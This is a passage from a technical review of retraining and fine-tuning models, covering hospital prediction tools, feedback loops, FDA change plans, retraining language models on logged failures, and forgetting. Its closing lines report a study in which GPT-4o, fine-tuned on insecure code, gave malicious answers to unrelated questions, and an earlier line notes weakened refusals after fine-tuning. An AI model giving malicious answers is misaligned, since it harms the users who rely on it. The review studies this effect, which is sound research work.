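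A related screening model from the same group was tried in Oxford, where the group had developed its approach. According to *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, it correctly excluded 58.5% of the uninfected patients whom clinicians had first triaged as suspected cases. This supports the usefulness of the screening method, but a trial in Oxford provides little evidence of how well the model would work at other hospitals.

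### What later studies found

Yang and colleagues updated every weight in their networks, which had only one hidden layer. They suggested that engineers could fine-tune just a few layers of a deeper network. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues found that fine-tuning only a few layers can be a poor choice in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026). They used 216,536 intensive-care stays from one Swiss and two US databases to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, six hours ahead.

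Updating only the final layers consistently did worse than other approaches, probably because the early layers were fitted to measurements as the first hospital recorded them, and freezing those layers preserved the mismatch with the new hospital's data. When the new hospital had up to 8,000 stays to train on, updating all the imported model's weights worked best on average. Tranchellini and colleagues call this "retraining" and reserve "fine-tuning" for updating only the final layers, but both are fine-tuning in the usual sense.

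With 8,000 to 32,000 local stays, a method called domain adaptation did best. It trains on patients from both places at once and penalises the network for representing the two groups differently:

total loss = error on original patients + error on local patients + λ × difference between the groups

λ sets how heavily the difference counts. This method requires the original hospital's patient records, which privacy rules may prevent that hospital from sharing. With even more local data, models trained wholly or partly on the new hospital's patients matched or beat the other approaches.

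An imported model is most useful when local data are very scarce. One network trained on US patients had an AUROC of 0.689 on Swiss patients. A network of the same type trained from scratch on 5% of the Swiss training data, about 1,200 stays, reached 0.567. Training on all the Swiss data raised that to 0.748.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of local data can improve a model substantially, but not for every outcome. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* (2025) describes an emergency department model tested on US records. After fine-tuning on 1% of the US data, its AUROC rose from 0.777 to 0.851 for predicting intensive-care admission and from 0.759 to 0.875 for predicting the need for breathing support. A simpler version that used only vital signs got worse at predicting septic shock after fine-tuning, with its AUROC falling from 0.905 to 0.878. The confidence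 intervals overlap slightly, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Before fine-tuning, the simpler version had outperformed the full one on all four outcomes, perhaps because hospitals record vital signs more uniformly than other data.

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) tested a model for predicting deaths in intensive care on three outside databases. Without adaptation, the model scored 0.834 and 0.868 on two of them but 0.489 on the third, from Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing. After local adaptation, it scored between 0.955 and 0.986. Yet the paper also cites another team's mortality model that reached about 0.87 on the Amsterdam database without adaptation, so Amsterdam's patients can't fully explain the low score. A mismatch in how the database recorded some measurement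 could also cause such a low score, and engineers might have been able to fix that directly.

### Live results from four US health systems

These later comparisons all used historical records, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) studied a model in live use. Epic, which supplies hospital records software, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals fine-tune it on their own patients' data. Epic says 731 hospitals now use it. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model before switching it on.

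| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC at these sites had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But this doesn't show that local fine-tuning helped, because Epic had also switched to a different type of model and addressed earlier design problems. Wong and colleagues say they can't judge the untuned version, since no site used it.

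The third column is the most useful for a hospital. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory. Fine-tuning on local patients did not remove the need for a local threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

False alarms remained a problem everywhere. If each score is counted as a separate prediction, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The evaluation also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores in that period. In Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so the 60% sensitivity applies only to the other 70%.

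Evidence from deployed tools is still rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a systematic review of 20 studies, found that only 2 evaluated a tool after clinical deployment.

### How a useful prediction spoils the next training set

A useful model changes how doctors treat patients, and treatment changes the outcomes that the hospital records. A hospital that keeps fine-tuning a model after it starts using it is therefore training on outcomes that the model has influenced, a problem that Yang and colleagues didn't face.

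Suppose 200 patients arrive with the same dangerous pattern of test results, and 100 of them would die under ordinary care. The model estimates their risk at 50% and flags everyone above 40%. Doctors respond and save 40 of the 100, so the records show 60 deaths among 200 patients, or 30%. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk for such patients at 30%, which is below the threshold, and stops flagging them. Doctors go back to ordinary care, and 100 of the next 200 such patients die.

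The records are accurate, and 30 per cent is the true death rate for these patients when doctors respond to an alert, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to send one. Resetting the threshold on the same records would cause a similar problem, because patients whom treatment saved now count as false alarms. These false alarms also make the original model look worse than it is. A hospital could mistake this for a real decline, retrain the model, and replace a good model with a bad one.

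*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this process with data from 130,000 patients. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. The numbers here come from the 2022 preprint.

In one simulation, the researchers divided intensive-care records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model to predict death on the first period and simulated using it in the second. For a share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if treatment had worked. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process for each remaining period.

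The smallest share tested was 5%. After one retraining, AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no effect on care. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so the model flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and to 0.41 when treatment prevented half of the correctly predicted deaths.

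These are large losses for such a small effect on patients, and another assumption may explain some of them. The researchers also assumed that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients the model correctly cleared, and they changed those patients' outcomes to death. If 10% of patients die, the original model correctly flags about 90 out of 1,000 patients and correctly clears about 396. Successful treatment of 5% of the first group would change four or five outcomes, and neglect of 1% of the second would change about four, so nearly half of the changed outcomes would come from neglect. The direction of the result is convincing, but the numbers are not a reliable forecast for a real hospital.

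Using one model can also spoil the training data for another, even one the hospital has not yet planned. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury to prevent some later deaths, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

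A model's alerts can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case, which makes the alert count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old model had already been sending alerts that could have raised the historical rates too.

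Retraining can improve a hospital model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) covers six years of forecasts of which emergency patients would need a bed. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so the more frequent updates brought no further gain. A forecast that helps managers prepare beds gives doctors little reason to change who is admitted, so the outcomes used to retrain it should remain more trustworthy than those for a model meant to prevent deaths, where doctors' responses to the predictions can change the outcomes.

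Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients whose predictions staff had acted on, and separately tried dropping those patients from the training data. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored specificity, and dropping patients removes many of the sickest people from the data. The cleanest outcomes would come from patients whose doctors never saw a score, but a hospital that believes its alerts save lives can't easily withhold them. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both Epic models without showing doctors the scores, but judged it infeasible for this reason.

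Either repair requires the hospital to know which patients a prediction affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking this promptly. They can't reconstruct it later from outcomes alone.

### Changes that a manufacturer plans in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device may need fresh authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes before the maker carries them out. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. A plan for a COVID-19 screening model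 might look like this (the details are invented):

| Matter to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A new threshold at each hospital, and fine-tuning of the weights once a year |
| Data | At least 200 infected local patients, with separate patients for training and testing, and a marker for anyone whose care an alert changed |
| Retraining | Which weights may change, and what decline in performance triggers an update |
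| Tests | At least 85% sensitivity on recent local patients, with no more false alarms than the current version |
| Update | Who approves the release, how staff learn of it, and when the hospital returns to the old version |
| Effects | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, including bias against groups of patients |

Such a plan can include local adaptation. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a plan may cover automatic or manual updates, applied to every device or only to a particular site or patient. The device must keep its intended use, and the maker must follow the plan exactly. Changes outside the plan still need authorisation if they normally would.

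When each hospital updates a model to have its own weights and threshold, a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the next, as the difference between the results at Michigan and MetroHealth suggests. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026), a systematic review, also warns that a strong score on local data may reflect overfitting to that hospital's practices. A plan should therefore require each site to test the model on patients from a later period than the training data.

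Even under an approved plan, not every decline in performance calls for retraining. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the cause of a decline before choosing between recalibration and retraining, then repeating all the tests done before the original release. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for each update. A rollback can quickly restore the old weights and threshold, but the patient records will still contain outcomes that the withdrawn version influenced. To keep those outcomes from distorting its next model, the hospital would need to have marked the affected patients while that version was in use.

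## Repeated retraining on logged failures

A company that runs a small language model can collect the model's failures, train on them and release a new version within a day. Repeating this sometimes keeps making the system more reliable, as one would expect if every round removes some failures. But much of the reported benefit comes from discarding bad training data and rejecting bad versions, and an operator can do both without training on the failures.

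### The loop and its noisy logs

One round usually has six steps:

1. Log requests and answers, and have a person or a judge model mark the failures.
2. Diagnose each failure. The cause may be the model, a broken tool, an outdated policy or a mistaken judge, and retraining is the right repair only for the model.
3. Write the correct answer for each failure that training can fix.
4. Train on the corrected examples, usually with some older ones mixed in to limit forgetting.
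5. Test the new version on the old failures, and also on requests that the previous version got right. This second check is a regression test.
6. Release the new version or keep the old one.

Finding real failures in the logs gets harder as the system improves. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real failures and 3% of good answers. If the system fails on 5% of 10,000 requests, the judge flags 450 real failures and 285 good answers, so 39% of its flags are wrong. If the failure rate drops to 1%, it flags 90 real failures and 297 good answers, so 77% are wrong. An operator who kept training on everything the judge flagged would then be training mostly on good answers mislabeled as failures.

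### Seven simulated deployments

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates repeated retraining for small models. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups the failures, sets aside those that training can't fix, and writes new inputs to check that each suspected weakness is real. It then builds a training set and retrains from the base model, so undoing a bad round only requires going back to the previous data. A new version may get at most two previously correct answers wrong in the regression test. Two lost answers per round can add up, so the claim Atreja and colleagues draw from this limit, that performance never falls from one round to the next, is too strong.

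To test the system, they built AdaptFT-Bench from public question sets. Its seven scenarios use synthetic logs, which a program made by adding noise to the questions. Some of the noise is harmless, such as typing errors. The rest is "poison", which makes an example unsafe to learn from. In one maths problem, "bought" became "didn't buy", but the stored answer still assumed a purchase. Each scenario has three stages of roughly 500 logs, with poison rates of 15%, 25% and 40%.

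The comparison method, naive retraining, trains once per stage on all the logs. About 30% of the noisy failures get no correction, so the model trains on its own wrong answers. About half of the poisoned examples get a wrong correction. Naive retraining must also release the resulting model, while Pioneer Agent gets up to two attempts per stage and can keep the old version.

The table shows scores before any noisy logs arrived and after all three stages. The last two rows use ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers or working programs.

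| Scenario | Pioneer Agent, before → after | Naive retraining, before → after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 → 81.2 | 71.6 → 64.7 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| GSM8K maths, Llama 3.2-3B | 27.8 → 34.8 | 19.8 → 14.5 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| ARC-Challenge science | 74.2 → 78.4 | 52.9 → 55.8 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.5 → 76.1 | 34.0 → 33.1 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| HumanEval programming | 89.0 → 90.3 | 74.4 → 72.5 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
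| XSum summaries | 38.9 → 43.1 | 10.9 → 6.5 | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| SAMSum summaries | 35.6 → 41.4 | 21.7 → 16.8 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

The largest final gap between Pioneer Agent and naive retraining was 43.0 percentage points, on TriviaQA, but Pioneer Agent was already 39.5 points ahead when both methods had trained only on clean data. Naive retraining lost only 0.9 points on TriviaQA, although the paper's abstract describes it as degrading by up to 43, and it improved slightly on ARC-Challenge. The noisy stages widened the gaps by 1.3 to 12.3 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much handling the logs well helped.

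### Filtering did more than the failures

Atreja and colleagues came closer to isolating the value of the logged failures in a separate experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B. They gave every training example, including the poisoned ones, a correct answer and tested each version on 572 questions.

| Training data | All questions | Noisy questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
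| All logs, 40% poisoned | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Clean examples only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Pioneer Agent's selection | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Training on everything raised accuracy by 7.8 points, so even badly polluted logs helped when the answers were right. Training only on clean examples raised it by 14.6 points. Pioneer Agent's selection, which included logged failures, added one more point, or about six questions out of 572, which is well within the margin of error.

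Atreja and colleagues suggest that learning from harmless noise made the model more robust, but it scored slightly lower on noisy questions than the model trained only on clean ones. In this experiment, the logged failures added little or nothing beyond what clean examples provided. They could be more useful to a company that lacks a large stock of clean examples resembling its traffic. This benchmark had such a stock because its logs were made from the same questions.

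### Two case studies on public data

Atreja and colleagues also report two "production-style" deployments without added noise. Their platform ran a small model on public test data and logged the results, so these logs didn't come from customers either.

In the first, the model sorted requests from the CLINC150 collection into 30 intents, such as checking a flight or changing a user name. It got 2,546 of 2,999 right, or 84.9%. Many failures had a clear pattern. For example, questions about flight status often began with "how long", and the model classed them as questions about the time. Pioneer Agent wrote 1,254 training examples, including pairs of similar requests with different correct labels.

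The new model got 450 of the 453 requests that the old model had failed right. The paper presents this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all the requests and the second covers only those 453. On a sample of 198 requests that the old model had got right, the new one got 197 right. If that rate holds for the rest, overall accuracy is about 99.5%. A sample this small can't rule out that the new model fails on nearly 3% of the requests the old one got right, which would make overall accuracy about 97.5%.

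Either would be a big improvement, but it may not carry over to new requests. Pioneer Agent trains on corrected failures and tests on all the failures, and Atreja and colleagues don't describe keeping the two sets separate in this case. The model may have memorised some of the 450 answers, and holding back a third of the failures for testing would have shown how many.

One of the three remaining failures was a question about the weather mislabelled as a question about how long a replacement card takes. Pioneer Agent added 17 examples to fix the other two, but the score fell to 98.5%, which meant about four more mistakes, so it went back to the earlier version. The drop could be ordinary variation between training runs, but there was no gain to justify a release. The whole exercise cost an estimated $3.48.

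The second case used CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. F1 rose from 0.345 to 0.810. The original model had marked 11,367 false names and missed 1,890 real ones, so Pioneer Agent trained on many passages that contained no names. It also switched to a larger model and raised the confidence threshold for reporting a name to 0.99, from the usual 0.5.

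The stricter threshold may account for much of the gain. If F1 was calculated over all the names together, the original model had found about 3,490 real ones. A stricter threshold that removed nine in ten false names and kept every real one would have raised F1 to 0.70 without training. This estimate is optimistic because a stricter threshold would also remove some real names. Atreja and colleagues don't report the original model's score at a threshold of 0.99, so it's unclear how much of the gain required training.

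### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Rejecting bad versions protects users, but the highest test score among several versions tends to overstate that version's accuracy. Suppose training produces five checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, that would each answer 80% of requests correctly. Each test score has a standard error of one point. The developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, which is probably above 80% by chance.

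For *n* equally good checkpoints with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected excess of the best score, in standard errors, is

*E*ₙ = *n* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the density of the normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve below *z*.

| Equally good checkpoints | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
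| 20 | 1.87 |

If five retrained models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their test scores have independent errors with a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 81.2% on average, even though that model is no better than the others. A standard error of one point requires 1,600 test questions. With 400 questions, the standard error is two points, and the highest score will exceed the true accuracy by about 2.3 points on average.

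Checkpoints are usually tested on the same questions, so their scores share some random error, and the shared part doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of *r*, the overestimate of the best checkpoint's score is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5, the best of five checkpoints scores about 0.8 points too high instead of 1.2.

Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint is still sensible, but the operator needs a held-out set that played no part in the choice to measure how good it is. If a disappointing result leads the operator to pick a different checkpoint, that set has become part of the selection, and the operator needs another one to support the final claim. A deployed system receives new requests every day, so most of the work in building these sets is labelling.

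On AdaptFT-Bench, Pioneer Agent could produce up to seven checkpoints per scenario. Atreja and colleagues measured them all on the same held-out questions and did not describe a separate set for the final score. With about 450 questions, the standard error is around two points, so the best of seven equally good checkpoints could score as much as 2.7 points above its true performance. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint could by itself explain the improvements of 1.3 points on HumanEval and 2.6 on TriviaQA.

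### Small gains on a manufacturer's documents

*CLAP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used real business data from an unnamed manufacturer. The model reads passages from company documents and extracts a figure with its unit, period and supporting evidence. The study compared LoRA fine-tuning with the base model on each of five batches of data, which had about 360 training examples and 100 test examples apiece.

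The average overall score rose from 0.8371 to 0.8469. The changes in the five batches were −0.0101, −0.0006, +0.0076, +0.0183 and +0.0336. With so few batches, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is wide, from about −0.011 to +0.031. Training may have helped a little, but five more batches could easily show no gain.

Under Li and colleagues' release rule, the operator promotes an adapter only if its quality at least matches the current version's and its risk is below a set limit. Risk covers factual errors, response time, lost abilities and how much training has changed the model. Otherwise the operator holds the adapter back, rejects it or tries it on a small share of traffic. The first two batches would fail on quality alone, which the average score would not have shown.

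All five reinforcement learning runs failed the rule. They passed the checks on their training data, but their KL divergence from the starting model then reached peaks of 168 to 6,712. The reward still rose in two of the runs, so an operator who watched only the reward might have released a badly unstable model.

Li and colleagues then trained an adapter specifically to work with retrieved documents and replayed 100 cases through the full application.

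| | Retrieval alone | Retrieval and adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 83 | 85 |
| All core fields correct | 71 | 78 |
| Correct document and page cited | 25 | 45 |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrived | 3.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

Without retrieval, the model got no values right, even with the adapter. Only the improvement in citations is clearly larger than chance would produce on 100 cases. This improvement is useful if staff check the sources, and probably justifies the extra 0.8 seconds. The adapted model still cited the right page less than half the time, although retrieval had found it in 98 cases.

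### A customer-service model retrained five times

Better evidence on repeated training comes from Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 31-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-5.4 in Keeta's customer service. The team first trained the model on past conversations, then retrained it five times on its own failures in live use. A separate, more capable model found the failures, and an independent reviewer had to confirm them. If a tool or policy caused the problem, engineers fixed the tool or policy instead of training the model to work around it.

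For each remaining failure, the team finds the model's first wrong decision and writes the smallest correction. They give a copy of the model the diagnosis and the correction, then train the original model, which gets neither, towards the copy's word choices. Other, more common methods worked less well with the same 280 or so corrections. Ordinary supervised training produced a model that called tools endlessly. Training the model to favour the corrected reply over the faulty one produced a model that handed customers to a human straight away. This second model completed only 15.1% of simulated cases, and because it did so little, it had fewer confirmed failures than the version Keeta released.

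A new version can replace the current one only if its average on two scores is at least as high. The scores are the percentage of simulated cases passed and the percentage without a confirmed failure. The new version must then go through a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and get a person's approval.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Live satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
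|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.00% | 6.42% | −4.57 |
| Round 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | −8.02 |
| Round 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | −4.87 |
| Round 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | −3.13 |
| Round 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | +0.34 |
| Round 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | +1.73 |

The system improved unevenly over five rounds. Nearly all of the fall in confirmed failures came in the first and last rounds, and live satisfaction fell after the first. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, which could have affected the simulated results. The live comparison is fairer because GPT-5.4 received the same software changes at the same time. However, few customers leave ratings, and the final lead of 1.73 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +6, which Jiang and colleagues reasonably call parity.

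The fifth round's higher combined score may be due to selection error. The team trained four candidates, scored them all on the same 559 cases and released the best. It scored 96.07, compared with 95.53 for the version it replaced, but the four candidates averaged 95.38. With a standard error of about 0.6, the highest of the four scores would be about 0.6 points too high on average, even if the candidates were equally good.

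The drop in confirmed failures is more convincing, since all four candidates had between 10 and 16, compared with about 23 for the previous version. But all four passed fewer simulated cases than the previous version. The fifth round therefore seems to have prevented some bad conversations while leaving a few more cases unresolved, and there are too few customer ratings to tell whether that was an improvement overall.

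## What fine-tuning changes outside its training data

Fine-tuning a model on logged failures can also change its answers to requests unlike any in the logs, because the same weights serve every request. Researchers who trained models on one kind of data and tested them on another have found lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, lost skills, weaker refusals of harmful requests and, after training on some kinds of flawed data, malicious answers to unrelated questions. Engineers can often avoid most of this damage with little loss of the intended gain, but they can't tell whether they have succeeded if they test only the task they trained on.

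### How a new last layer distorts old features

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from image classifiers. A pretrained network turns an image into features, which are internal measurements of properties such as shape and texture. To sort images into new categories, engineers add a final layer, usually starting with random weights, that turns the features into an answer. They can then train the whole network or only the new layer.

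*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on ten data sets. Each data set had one test on images from the same source as the training data and another on shifted images, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs.

| What the researchers trained | Familiar images | Shifted images |
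|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Whole network | 85% | 59% |
| Last layer first, then whole network | about 86% | about 69% |

Someone who tested only on images like those in the training data would train the whole network to gain two points, and would miss the seven-point loss on images from a different distribution.

A very small model can illustrate the damage. Its answer is *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ is a pretrained feature and *v* is the new last layer. The correct answer is always *x*₁ + *x*₂. Pretraining has already set *b*₁ and *b*₂ to their ideal value of 1, so only *v* needs to change, from its random starting value of 0.2 to 1.

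1. Every training example happens to have *x*₂ = 0. For the input (1, 0), the model answers 0.2 instead of 1.
2. Training reduces this error by raising both *v* and *b*₁, because both affect the answer. It leaves *b*₂ alone, because *b*₂ has no effect when *x*₂ is zero.
3. With small training steps, *v* ends at 0.79 and *b*₁ at 1.26. Their product is 1, so the model gets every training example right.
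4. For the new input (0, 1), the model relies on *b*₂, which is still 1, and answers 0.79 instead of 1.

Training only *v* would have raised it to 1, which is right for both inputs. This is also why the two-stage method works. Once the last layer is good, little error remains to distort the features, and Kumar and colleagues found that the features then changed 10 to 100 times less. Stopping early did not help full fine-tuning, which did worse on shifted images at every point in training than training only a new last layer.

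Training the whole network gave better results on both tests when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small. That may be why last-layer training failed for the sepsis models that Tranchellini and colleagues studied, whose early layers were suited to another hospital's measurements. Language models usually keep their trained last layer during fine-tuning, so they mostly avoid this problem, but they can still lose abilities that the training examples don't exercise.

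### Averaging the old and new weights

Fine-tuning only a model's last layer can still make it less accurate on data unlike the fine-tuning data. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web, can sort images into categories without fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, cite results in which training CLIP's last layer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on a new set of similar photographs but fell on sketches, sculptures and other unusual images. Average accuracy over five test sets that differ from ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 71.8%.

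Wortsman and colleagues' remedy is to average each weight before and after fine-tuning:

*w*(α) = (1 − α) · *w*(before) + α · *w*(after)

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about future shifts. Compared with earlier methods, averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on the five shifted sets and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. On six other kinds of shift, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and it lowered accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points. Averaging produces a single model, so running it takes no extra compute.

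Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and accuracy happens to stay high everywhere on the line between the two sets. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network with useless outputs.

Results for language models are less encouraging. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) mixed each of three tuned models with its base model. For two of them, even a small share of the base model lowered performance, severely in one case. The third improved slightly overall, but with moderate forgetting. The researchers suspect these models had moved too far from their bases. *Model Merging* (2026) lists cases in which averaging restored instruction following, including in a model tuned for robotics, but notes that few researchers have studied the practice systematically. An operator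 can try averaging in minutes after a short fine-tuning run, but it may not help after a long one.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and RL, and tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods produced similar gains on the new task, RL barely changed the benchmark scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, sometimes steeply.

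They found that the best predictor of forgetting under either method was the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task's inputs. In a small image network that they could train to completion many times, a curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (*R*² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL accounted for 71%. Such a predictor would let an operator estimate the damage without having to list every old ability.

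RL tends to produce a smaller divergence than supervised training because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a support assistant answers a question with reply A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, and only C is wrong. RL that rewards A and B equally and removes C would ideally leave A at 80% and B at 20%, a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. If experienced staff always write B, supervised training on their replies pushes the model towards giving B every time. That model would also always be correct, but its divergence would be 2.30.

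Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct solution closest to the base model in KL divergence. The proof averages KL over the new model's outputs, while their best predictor of forgetting averages it over the base model's. This difference is minor, because the two versions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network (0.96 and 0.93).

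Further experiments suggest that RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers. Training on only the correct ones, resampled as the model changed, worked about as well as full RL. A method that used other models' answers, both good and bad, caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise KL caused even less forgetting than RL.

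Later tests have given weaker support for KL as a predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting increased with KL on one data set but often decreased with it on another, although each correlation used only six runs. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), another small study, two models drifted almost equally far by a different measure, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) again found that RL caused less forgetting than supervised training, but KL did not fully explain the difference.

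We should also expect exceptions because limiting KL on the current task protects old tasks only if their inputs are similar, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Fine-tuning could barely change an assistant's replies to billing questions and still change its replies to bereaved customers. A large KL is a useful warning, but tests are still needed when KL is small.

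### A lower learning rate may be enough

An operator should try a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, before switching to RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that lower rates reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the gain on the new task then fell short of RL's. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the earlier paper's most severe case of supervised forgetting and found settings that matched RL's gain with essentially no loss of earlier ability. In a separate tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points on older tasks.

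The researchers also compared ordinary supervised training with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer, much as Keeta's model did. They chose each method's settings based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in average performance on nine older abilities.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old abilities | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old abilities |
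|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised training and self-distillation are close on science and tool use, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. Choosing settings for the new task alone would have raised supervised training's science score by another 2.2 points and lowered its score on old abilities by another 7.1. So careless tuning explains much, but not all, of the forgetting that researchers had blamed on supervised training. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with RL much less extensively than with self-distillation, so RL could still have an advantage on harder tasks.

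The source of the approved answers also affects how much a model forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the large model's. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that fitting the style of correct answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong ones. A model fine-tuned on replies by a company's best staff may therefore lose old abilities even if every reply is correct.

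### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

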